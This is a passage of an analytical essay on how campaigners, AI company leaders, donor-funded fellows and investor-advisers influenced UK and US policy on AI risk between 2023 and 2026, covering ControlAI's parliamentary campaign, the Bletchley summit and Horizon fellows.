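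Signatories also have aims of their own. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer, is the public face of the campaign. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes her warning of an existential risk, but she also complains that Britain relies entirely on American and Chinese models. She said success would include large investment in British AI as well as official recognition of the threat. Ahmed put the number of supporters in late July at "more than 125", and the Labour MP Alex Sobel gave a similar figure when arguing for his bill in September. The count was already 125 in early May, so either the organisation had not updated its round number or growth had slowed, even though the break-in at Hugging Face had become public in July.

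### From signatures to parliamentary business

On 10 December 2025, MPs debated AI safety for 90 minutes in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, where debates don't lead to binding votes. Iqbal Mohamed, who secured the debate, quoted the 2023 extinction statement and cited Hinton's view that the existential threat is above 50%. He thanked staff of PauseAI, another campaign group, for helping him prepare. Sarah Russell pointed out people from ControlAI in the public gallery, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief, which republishes the parliamentary record.

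Campaigners against extinction from AI had helped to prepare the debate, but only two of the 13 backbench speeches, Mohamed's and one other, dwelt on superintelligence. The rest mostly discussed present harms, on topics such as chatbots and mental health, deepfakes, fraud, copyright, bias against women, and jobs. One MP described running an AI copy of himself for constituents. The Conservative spokesman called it naive at best to expect hostile states to observe international protocols on AI. The House resolved that it had considered AI safety, and the minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to say when a bill might come.

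In a debate on 8 January 2026, the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked how the government would keep advanced AI controllable, quoting the head of MI5, the domestic security service, on "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Later that month, ministers took an oral question on superintelligence. The government replied that people still dispute what the term means and whether superintelligence is achievable, and that its AI Security Institute was watching for signs of it (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). On 29 January, the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a debate by asking about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligence, and thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

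Lord Hunt's thanks to ControlAI are unusually good evidence of agenda-setting, because he named the outside group that had helped him as he raised its issue. But the MI5 warning gave peers a respectable official source for the same worry, so some might have taken up the subject without ControlAI.

The UK government rejected the moratorium. In *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026), a minister tells peers that Britain can best protect itself from future harms by becoming a leader in developing and deploying AI. Companies that oppose limits on AI make the same argument, but this doesn't show that the government got it from them, since any government seeking economic growth could reach it on its own.

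On 18 March 2026, Sobel, who had signed the statement, tabled new clause 12 (NC12) to a government bill on cyber security. He drafted it with ControlAI's input, and 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. The clause would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and would require a report on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* notes that the clause would define superintelligence in law, perhaps for the first time, as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability".

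UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) defines the emergency it covers as a compromise of important networks to which an AI system contributes "through autonomous or non-autonomous means". This would include attacks by hackers who direct an AI tool, so an MP could support the amendment without believing that AI might escape human control. That made the amendment easier to support, but support for it is therefore a less clear sign of what an MP believes about loss of control.

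The Commons had still not considered NC12 in early June. When MPs finished with the bill on 16 June, they voted on three amendments. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records that one of these, which would have required only a published strategy on reliance on foreign technology, lost by 255 votes to 77. A majority that rejected a strategy document was very unlikely to grant a shutdown power, and there is no sign that the Commons adopted NC12. The bill then went to the Lords, where peers were tabling amendments in August.

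Sobel made a much more ambitious attempt on 8 September 2026, when he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. ControlAI had drawn up the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. It would ban the development of superintelligence in Britain, restrict the steps leading to it, and create criminal offences punishable by large fines or prison. It would also require the government to seek a worldwide ban. The bill defines the banned systems as those that could seriously damage national security by overriding or evading the authorities. Sobel told MPs that such a system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

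UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists the item as a Ten Minute Rule Motion, which gives a backbencher ten minutes to argue for a new bill. Members use it mostly for publicity, since bills introduced this way get very little parliamentary time. The government had already refused its support. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers did not consider a ban the "right approach" but were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. By then a new prime minister had appointed an AI minister to the cabinet, and the summer's incidents had been in the news for weeks, so any narrower measures could have causes besides the campaign.

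In terms of the four stages, ControlAI obtained access and won attention. It may have changed some beliefs, though signatures can't show how many. At the decision stage, the government has openly said no. ControlAI has about 47 MPs, far fewer than the climate campaign that lgonza uses for comparison. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask collected signatures from 412 MPs, 64% of the Commons, for a motion in favour of a climate law, and the government announced a bill 18 months after the campaign's launch.

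### Access without office or wealth

García Martínez writes that ControlAI began with no contacts in Parliament and relied on unsolicited emails and persistent follow-up. About three people worked full time on British parliamentarians. The organisation had money for between nine and 15 staff, polls commissioned from YouGov and a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, but politicians did not meet it in the hope of a data centre in their constituency or a later job. Several MPs and their staff told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

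ControlAI has since used the same method abroad. In the United States, lgonza reports, it briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months, with a little over one full-time employee. In Canada, one employee met about 100 lawmakers, and Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, says this work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. The witnesses included two people from ControlAI, as well as Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which supported the 2026 survey of security practitioners. The claim that ControlAI's work led to the hearings is its own, but the witness list shows that campaigners got to define the problem in front of a national legislature.

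The limits of this kind of access are clearest in Britain, where backbenchers and peers can ask questions, hold debates and introduce bills, but ministers control most of the time available for passing them. ControlAI briefed the prime minister's office, but lgonza counts only about one documented ministerial meeting for the group, compared with at least 530 for industry, between late 2024 and the end of 2025.

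## Meetings with company leaders in London and Washington in 2023

ControlAI spent more than a year persuading backbenchers and peers one at a time. In May 2023, the heads of three leading AI companies met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in Downing Street, and company leaders met senior officials in Washington the same month. By early November, Britain had hosted an international summit on AI safety and founded an institute to test AI models, and President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI. British ministers published a document at almost every step, and these documents show that they had written about existential risk before the executives arrived, so the meetings may not fully explain these results.

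### British policy before the Downing Street meeting

The UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, published on 29 March 2023, proposed a central unit to monitor AI risks that no single regulator covers. The unit would track "high impact but low probability" risks, such as existential risks from AGI and threats to biosecurity.

The policy around this passage was permissive. Ministers did not intend to legislate at first, or to create an AI regulator. They asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including fairness and transparency, and wrote that government should tolerate some risk rather than intervene in every case. In her foreword, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, mentioned physical harm, national security and mental health, but not extinction.

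It is unclear who suggested the line about existential risk. Ministers wrote that discussions with industry, research organisations and regulators had informed their plans for the central functions, so AI companies may have influenced it. But British officials could also learn about the subject from academics who had no AI products to sell. Researchers linked to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge welcomed the passage and said they looked forward to advising the government on putting it into practice.

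On 24 April, the government gave £100 million to a new Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large general-purpose systems such as those behind ChatGPT. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* presented the money mainly as an investment in growth. Ministers planned to spend it on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months, and cited research suggesting that wide adoption could triple the growth rate of national productivity. Donelan said the taskforce would prioritise safety and reliability, on the grounds that businesses and the public would not adopt systems they didn't trust. The announcement does not mention extinction or loss of control.

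When the British government announced £100 million for a new AI taskforce, ChatGPT had been available for five months. The Future of Life Institute had also published its open letter of March 2023, which called on developers to pause training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. Elon Musk supported the letter, as IBTimes UK's *British government announces £100 million investment into new AI Taskforce* noted. Ministers did not express alarm about human extinction when they described the funding, their largest new commitment on AI safety.

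### The meeting of 24 May and the summit announcement

Sunak and Chloe Smith, then technology secretary, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic on 24 May. According to their joint statement, which the UK government published as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats".

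The statement reveals little about what the executives wanted. The participants discussed voluntary measures that the companies were considering and ways for countries to cooperate, and the executives agreed to work closely with the taskforce. The statement contains no record of anyone requesting or promising a law, and it does not identify who brought up existential threats. The executives may have persuaded Sunak to take the danger seriously, or he may have asked them about a risk his white paper had listed eight weeks earlier.

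But the government had changed its description of the taskforce. In the joint statement, the taskforce's work was to "advance approaches to AI safety which will inform international approaches", whereas a month earlier ministers had mostly talked about productivity and public services.

The extinction statement, which all three executives had signed, came out six days after the meeting. Sunak announced the summit on 7 June. In the UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, officials wrote that dozens of leading experts had warned the week before that AI could endanger humanity "in similar ways to pandemics or nuclear weapons". Officials took this distinctive comparison from the extinction statement, which had been public for eight days, so they did not need a private meeting to find it.

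The press release attributed the warning to "experts" without mentioning that they included Hassabis and Amodei, whom it quoted in support of the summit. The other endorsements from outside government also came from companies: Microsoft, the American data firm Palantir and the British AI firm Faculty. Officials used the same announcement to promote investment, noting that OpenAI and Anthropic had just opened London offices and that Palantir would base its European AI development in Britain.

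Sunak was about to meet Biden in Washington and wanted to persuade him that Britain should take a leading role on AI, according to ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023). He hoped for a global regulator based in Britain and an international research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

In his *PM London Tech Week speech* on 12 June, Sunak (2023) told technology companies that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us" about dangers that extended to "the most extreme risks of all". He wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, and said the £100 million for the taskforce meant Britain was "dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government". His ministers had set aside the same £100 million seven weeks earlier, but mainly for infrastructure and public services.

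On 18 June, the UK government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce. It confirmed in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that safety research would be a key focus in the months before the summit.

In the London Tech Week speech, Sunak also announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. This is the most concrete result that can be linked to the Downing Street meeting, where the same three companies had discussed voluntary measures with him less than three weeks earlier. No law required the companies to grant access, so the government needed their agreement. The access gave officials a way to check some of what companies claimed about their systems, which American security practitioners would complain of lacking in 2026. But the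 companies could still decide how much to show. A week after the speech, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it remained unclear what they had promised to share.

### The Bletchley summit and its guest list

In September, the government renamed its new body the Frontier AI Taskforce, a minister told UK Parliament. The prime minister's two representatives for the summit, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, began talks with other countries and leading AI developers. Donelan, who had returned as technology secretary, also held a roundtable with civil society groups, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction*.

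On 26 October, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) explained his reasons for the summit. He first said that terrorists and criminals might use AI, then that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of it completely. He quoted the core sentence of the extinction statement. He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk and that some experts thought it would never happen, but said leaders had a responsibility to act when "so many of the biggest developers of this technology themselves warn of these risks".

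Sunak named company leaders' warnings as a reason for acting, which links them to a decision more directly than any other passage in the British documents does. But he was relying on their public statements, as ControlAI's adviser later did with backbenchers. He also used the warnings to argue for checks on the firms. He said that only the developers were testing their models, and that government should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He therefore promised an AI Safety Institute to examine new models, but refused to "rush to regulate" and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

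Four days later, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak. Connected by Data, a campaign group, coordinated it with the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that focused too much on "remote 'existential risks'" of systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules. The harms they cited included workers fired by an algorithm, people unfairly profiled for loans, biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing. Signatories ranged from Amnesty International to the main American union federation. They also included Tabitha Goldstaub, who had chaired the AI Council, which had advised the same government on AI, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded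 ‘missed opportunity’*.

The organisers had already answered much of this criticism. Tech Monitor quotes Clifford as writing that there would be about 100 attendees, roughly split between ministers, heads of frontier AI companies, academics and civil society representatives. He argued that because the summit was "narrowly focused on frontier risk", it made sense to invite the companies building the most powerful models. He denied that he was letting large firms "pull up the drawbridge". Bletchley Park's small size also limited numbers, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). In the UK government's *AI Safety Summit summary of pre-summit engagement*, officials wrote that they had sought wider views beforehand because attendance was limited.

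The government published its list of attending organisations, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), on 31 October.

| Category on the government's list | Organisations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 | Ada Lovelace Institute, Center for AI Safety, Royal Society |
| Industry and related bodies | 40 | OpenAI, Meta, Tencent, techUK |
| Governments, not counting Britain | 27 | United States, China, Kenya |
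| Multilateral organisations | 7 | United Nations, European Commission |

By this count, companies did not outnumber the academics and civil society groups. But the categories are loose. The civil society group includes a government research funder and the research arm of Cohere, an AI company, and the industry group includes some organisations that study AI safety. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that 20 of the 40 industry bodies were headquartered in the United States.

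The letter's claim about exclusion was therefore too broad. Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, supported the letter but were on the guest list. Some of the invited groups used their position to make a similar argument. In the AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*, they asked governments to regulate well-established harms, such as automated decisions about workers' pay and access to benefits. The trade unions had a stronger case that they were excluded, because none were on the list.

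Clifford's defence explains why he invited the companies, but it assumes that the summit should focus on frontier risk. Once the organisers had chosen that subject, people who knew about unreleased models seemed more natural guests than a union official who knew about unfair dismissal. This is agenda-setting in Bachrach and Baratz's sense, because nobody had to vote against the unions' concerns to leave them at the margins.

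The summit's discussions also covered present harms. Clifford later told a Commons committee that alongside the sessions on misuse, others dealt with how AI might affect society, including through bias, discrimination and election interference (the transcript is on the UK Parliament website). He added that some people called these the short-term risks, but he thought all the risks on the agenda were short-term. Critics could fairly object to the summit's balance, but less fairly claim that it ignored present harms.

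In the Bletchley Declaration, the summit's joint text, governments recognised that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they did not mention extinction or existential risk. This language was milder than that of Sunak, who had quoted the word "extinction" in a speech a week earlier, but the declaration needed the agreement of other governments, including China and the United States. According to a ministerial statement recorded by UK Parliament, 28 governments signed it.

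On 2 November, the second day of the summit, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* sets out a remit ranging from social harms, such as biased systems, to the "unlikely but extreme risk" that people lose all control of AI. It includes supporting quotations from seven company leaders but none from a union or civil liberties group. Altman and Amodei welcomed an institute that could evaluate models. Nick Clegg of Meta, whose executives had not signed the extinction statement, asked for work on AI's current problems as well as on "technology that does not yet exist".

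That evening Sunak interviewed Musk. The Irish News' *Who is and is not coming to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) had reported that Musk would stream the conversation, and Sunak advertised it as "exclusively on X", Musk's platform. Musk had backed a pause in AI development in March, but by November he also had an AI start-up, xAI, which was on the guest list. The conversation came too late to influence the summit's results, but it is evidence of the standing that company owners enjoyed. Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* argues that although the guest list looked balanced, officials and journalists focused almost entirely on chief executives and treated them as impartial experts despite their commercial interests.

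### Hearings, forums and an executive order in Washington

American officials met many of the same people. On 4 May 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris received the heads of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House. Later that month, Mike Johnson, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, hosted an event in the Capitol where Altman spoke to members of Congress. Both hosts said they wanted to "educate" their colleagues. Oxford Political Review reports that many of those present reacted to a live demonstration of ChatGPT as if they were at a magic show, and that the event helped to win lawmakers over.

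Altman then testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee, alongside two other witnesses. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, invited him to "tell us what rules to implement". Witnesses are seldom invited so openly to set the agenda. Altman responded by proposing a federal agency that would license the most capable models, a stricter approach than Sunak's government had in mind. Critics objected that licences could protect established companies from new competitors.

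Congress did not create the agency, but in July the White House secured voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The commitments included letting independent experts test the companies' models before release and sharing information about risks. Both these commitments and the access that three of the companies had offered Sunak in June depended on the companies' cooperation, and neither carried a penalty for breaking a promise.

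Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held the first of his AI Insight Forums in September 2023, a meeting closed to the public on how Congress should regulate AI. According to Oxford Political Review, 13 of the 22 reported attendees were chief executives of technology companies. The other nine were researchers, labour leaders and user advocates. Deborah Raji, a researcher and one of the few civil society guests, complained that academics and advocacy groups were badly underrepresented. She suspected that officials wrongly assumed such people knew less about the technology.

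Unions were represented at Schumer's forum but not on the published list of Bletchley participants. The forum is harder to study than Altman's hearing, though, because it was closed. Anyone can use the hearing transcript to compare Altman's proposals with later bills, but there is little record of the forum beyond what participants choose to reveal, so it would be very difficult to find out if an executive talked a senator out of an idea there.

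Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. LBC's *Global representatives gather for Rishi Sunak’s AI safety summit* reports that the order's stated aim was for America to lead both in benefiting from AI and in managing its dangers. The order required companies to notify the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share their safety test results. Probably no model had reached that level at the time. Officials were to pay particular attention to models that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, carry out powerful cyber attacks or evade human control.

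Both Altman's proposal and the order singled out the most powerful models. A licence would have let the government stop a company from releasing a model, while the order's reporting rule gave it only information. The order also covered many present harms, including discrimination and fraud. Altman may have helped make a separate category for frontier models seem sensible, but he did not get the agency he had asked for.

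### How much the meetings explain

The British government's white paper had already named existential risk before the Downing Street meeting, so company leaders did not introduce the government to the idea there. The pause letter is unlikely to have prompted that passage either, because it came out only days before the white paper, and governments take months to draft such documents. The change that needs explaining came between April and June, when ministers went from mentioning the risk in a box in a policy document to making it the focus of an international summit.

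The timing suggests that something in May prompted the change, because ChatGPT and the pause letter were already public when ministers announced the taskforce as an investment in growth. The main candidates are Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, the meeting with the three executives and the extinction statement. BusinessCloud mentioned Hinton's resignation in its report of Sunak's London Tech Week speech, and Hinton was an obvious example of the "pioneers" Sunak had in mind. All three events took place within a month and conveyed much the same message, so the dates alone can't show which mattered most. The change may also have been a slow reaction to ChatGPT. *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, a response to the white paper from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, described a general rise in concern about "societal-scale risks" since March.

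Sunak's ambition for Britain explains part of the change. By hosting the first summit and the first testing institute, Britain could claim leadership in AI without matching American spending, and it might also attract the companies' offices. This ambition explains why he wanted a summit better than it explains why he mentioned extinction, which is an odd subject to raise when seeking investment. A summit on AI in medicine would also have served that ambition. Sunak seems to have thought the extreme risks deserved attention in their own right, or at least to have noticed that the companies he wanted to attract were worried about them too.

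Sunak showed no sign of coming to think the danger likely. Ministers had called existential risk "high impact but low probability" in March, and in October he still placed loss of control among the "most unlikely" cases. The documents show a large increase in attention but hardly any change in stated belief. This is consistent with a politician responding to the seriousness of a possible outcome and to the reputation of the people describing it. Don Beyer, the Virginia congressman, reasoned similarly.

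The same companies had excellent access in London and Washington, and in both they talked about the dangers of their most powerful models. Sunak quoted the extinction statement and built a summit around frontier risk, while Biden signed a much broader order in which loss of control was one concern among many. If meetings with executives determined what governments focused on, the results should have been more alike. The two governments had different plans, and officials apparently took from the companies what suited those plans.

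The evidence that company leaders used their access to keep laws off the agenda in 2023 is weaker. Sunak did resist binding rules, and the companies that praised his institute could carry on without them. But the white paper had ruled out immediate legislation before the May meeting. In it, ministers wrote that industry had praised their "pragmatic and proportionate approach", so firms probably encouraged this policy earlier. Ministers also reported industry complaints that the lack of cross-cutting rules created uncertainty, so companies were not simply asking the government to stay away.

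The access pledge remains the clearest case of the three companies' influence. Sunak needed either their consent or an act of Parliament to test their unreleased models, whereas he could have called a summit without their approval and quoted the extinction statement without meeting them. By cooperating, the companies allowed him to take the risk seriously without legislating, and they helped decide what form his response would take.

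### After 2023

The institute survived a change of government and still tests frontier models. In February 2025, the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute, a name that put more emphasis on threats such as cyber attacks and weapons. Donald Trump revoked the American executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which also ended its reporting threshold.

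## Advisers and staff with industry or donor ties

An executive usually gets an hour or so with a minister, whereas an adviser in the minister's office is there every day. Staff draft the briefing papers, suggest witnesses for hearings and often write the first version of a bill. They can shape how a politician understands a problem before anyone outside the office knows the politician is interested in it. A senator who reads a memo on AI-designed pathogens may never learn that its author could as easily have written about biased hiring software. This influence is hard to trace because the senator's name goes on the letter or bill and the staff member's usually doesn't.

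Many government advisers and staff who work on AI have ties to industry or wealthy donors. Some work in government offices while a charity pays their salaries. Others hold public posts while keeping investments in technology companies. Critics accuse both groups of conflicts of interest, although the two have often argued for opposing positions on existential risk.

### The Horizon fellows

Brendan Bordelon's October 2023 Politico article, *How a Billionaire-Backed Network of AI Advisers Took Over Washington*, was about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places people with technical backgrounds in government offices and think tanks. Horizon's first funder was Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The foundation gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and is a major funder of effective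 altruism.

Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, summarised Politico's reporting that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows. Three worked for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer. A fourth had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, who had just announced a plan for licensing AI. Others worked in the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments and for two congressional committees that were helping to develop AI rules. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict companies sooner.

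Horizon trains its recruits part-time for about ten weeks, then lets fellows and host offices choose each other. It pays those who find a match for a year or two, so the host office gets a specialist without paying for one. In 2023, most fellows received $105,000 a year and recent graduates $70,000, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023).

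Horizon's funding is harder to trace. Open Philanthropy provided almost $3 million for the first class of fellows. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, another foundation run by Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million of this, or 39%. Another 47% came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which distribute money on behalf of other donors. The filings don't identify those donors, so an outsider can't tell how much of Horizon's income comes from people with a stake in AI companies.

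The alleged conflict of interest rests largely on two connections between the funder and AI companies. Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, when OpenAI was still a non-profit laboratory. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, in 2021. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that he moved this stake, by then worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The charity, rather than Moskovitz personally, now stands to gain if Anthropic prospers.

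Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" to help write laws about itself. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes this criticism and Horizon's reply that it takes no policy positions and that host offices decide what fellows work on. Horizon also said it did not screen applicants for ideology. The newspaper counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told the Chronicle that Horizon refuses money from donors who want to influence particular policies. Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine denied that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows, according to The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles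 Throughout Washington*.

Stretton's description fits the fellow who came from OpenAI better than the programme as a whole, whose largest known funder is a foundation. Zwetsloot, who once worked at OpenAI as a contractor for a few months, said that people who leave AI companies are sometimes among their sharpest critics. But his assurances mostly address the charge that donors instruct fellows, and donors can influence Congress without doing so. A foundation that pays for specialists in AI and biotechnology gives Congress more people who can explain a dangerous model or an engineered virus, but no extra experts in housing or pensions. That can raise the priority of a subject even if the fellows disagree about it. They apparently do disagree, since some have published essays against apocalyptic claims about AI, and one studied how to audit AI tools for equity.

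### Whether fellows changed any text

Sam Altman had called for licences before Blumenthal proposed them, but this is not strong evidence that the fellow, a former OpenAI employee, influenced the senator's plan. Altman made the request at a public hearing of a committee on which Blumenthal sits, so the senator could have learned of the idea without the fellow. Showing that the fellow mattered would require an earlier draft without the idea, or a memo from the fellow recommending it.

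Rounds is a similar case, because his main worry is AI-made pandemics and Horizon recruits biotechnology specialists. His Horizon fellow may have alerted him to the danger, but he could also have learned of it from a security briefing or a scientist.

The most specific evidence concerns exports of advanced chips. Horizon's profiles describe one fellow "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Another, at the Commerce Department bureau that administers the controls, researched whether the controls could reduce combined AI and biological risks. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana had a Horizon fellow in his office when it worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia and China. Banks later introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would let American customers buy top-end chips ahead of foreign ones. Senators added it to their version of the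 annual defence bill. Banks's office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the act.

None of this shows that a fellow wrote any clause. Even if one did, that would reveal little about whether legislators worry about existential risk. Supporters of effective altruism often favour the controls because they fear what careless developers might build, but legislators who have never thought about extinction also want to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military. A fellow who cared about extinction could therefore help with such a bill without persuading anyone else to worry about it.

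### Outside-funded staff in the Biden White House

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, non-profits and other organisations, which often continue to pay them. Press accounts also cite the law as the basis for placing fellows in Congress. Loans of staff to agencies are routine. The National Science Foundation alone asked for money in its 2025 budget to help support 1,630 such positions, most of which presumably had nothing to do with AI.

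Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, used the act to promote different concerns. He had earlier chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created. Under Biden, he helped fund positions in the White House science office, where he held no post. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) describes technology executives helping to pay for dozens of science jobs in the administration. One of the science office's priorities was algorithmic discrimination, a present harm, so outside money did not go only to people worried about extinction.

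Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, objected to both donors. In a letter of 1 July 2024 released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he noted that agencies had met every 180-day deadline in Biden's executive order on AI after hiring only 150 people into AI roles. He suspected that borrowed staff had done much of the remaining work. Existing employees could also have done it, and Cruz did not say how many staff were borrowed. That number would have been hard to find because agencies do not have to report these assignments to the government's personnel office.

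Cruz concluded that "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy from the inside, but the two funders he named, Schmidt and Moskovitz, are rich individuals whose aims differ from each other's and from those of many companies. His point about secrecy is stronger, because the public has no register of borrowed staff. He also listed officials who had worked for AI developers, such as Paul Christiano of the American AI Safety Institute, who once led a team at OpenAI, but anyone could look up those career moves.

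Jason Matheny founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and then joined the Biden White House, where he used the 1970 act to hire Benjamin Buchanan, a senior researcher at CSET. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. But the documents that the Washington Examiner obtained show that the federal government reimbursed Georgetown every month for Buchanan's salary while he worked at the White House.

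Buchanan became one of the main designers of restrictions on chip exports to China. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep export controls. A donor's network and a company in which the donor had invested both supported export controls, but this doesn't show who persuaded whom. Buchanan said he followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

Matheny made a more direct claim of influence. In October 2023, when he was running RAND, a large research organisation, he told an internal meeting that its analyses had "informed new export controls" and a major executive action due the following week. Biden signed his AI order that month. As chief executive, Matheny had reason to make RAND's work sound important to staff, and his remark does not show which provisions RAND influenced. Cruz asked for that information in September 2024, when he wrote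 to Matheny about RAND's part in drafting the order (Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) lists his questions).

American conflict-of-interest law would not have covered most of these connections. It generally bars executive branch officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, those of close family or those of their employer, unless they receive a waiver. It does not extend to ties with a foundation that funds the employer or a donor who wants only a particular policy.

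### Investors in charge of policy

The British government gave technology investors more authority than any fellow had. In April 2023, Ian Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times that warned of extreme risks and called for a slower race towards "God-like AI". Two months later, he took charge of the government's AI taskforce. Matt Clifford, a co-founder of the start-up investor Entrepreneur First, helped to prepare the Bletchley summit. In January 2025, however, the Labour government published his plan for expanding computing capacity and the use of AI across the economy, which shows that the direction of an adviser's influence can depend on what ministers ask for.

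Donald Trump chose David Sacks, a venture capitalist, as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in December 2024. Sacks was a special government employee, a status for people who work no more than 130 days in any 12 months, and he remained a partner at the investment firm Craft Ventures. White House ethics waivers let him work on both subjects while keeping some related investments. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) accuses him of steering policy to the industry's benefit. He left the post in March 2026, when he became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, as The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down* reported. The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) says the council advises the president on strengthening American leadership.

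Sriram Krishnan, who came from another venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, did much of the drafting. When he announced his departure in June 2026, he listed "architecting and publishing" the administration's AI Action Plan among his achievements, along with an executive order on national AI policy. Both documents promoted rapid AI development with light regulation. Financial Express' *Trump’s Indian-origin AI advisor steps down* reproduces his list, which is far stronger evidence of authorship than anything known about the Horizon fellows.

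But Krishnan supported at least one safety measure. In May 2026, he was on the team that got Google, Microsoft and xAI to give the government early access to new models for security assessment, according to The Straits Times' *Trump AI policy adviser Krishnan is giving up White House role*. Britain had obtained a similar promise from three companies in 2023. In both countries, advisers with investment backgrounds accepted government testing as long as it remained voluntary.

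Sacks is the clearest case of an adviser changing a decision, and he did so after leaving his White House post. Some officials had become alarmed that new models could find security flaws, and by spring 2026 the administration was preparing an order on government access to models before their release. Sacks persuaded Trump to delay signing it, arguing that a voluntary system could turn into a requirement for government approval. Trump signed weeks later, after the early access period had shrunk from 90 days to a maximum of 30. The Spokesman-Review's *Top Trump artificial intelligence adviser to leave the White House* reports these events and adds that people in Sacks's position no longer face the ethics constraints that apply inside government.

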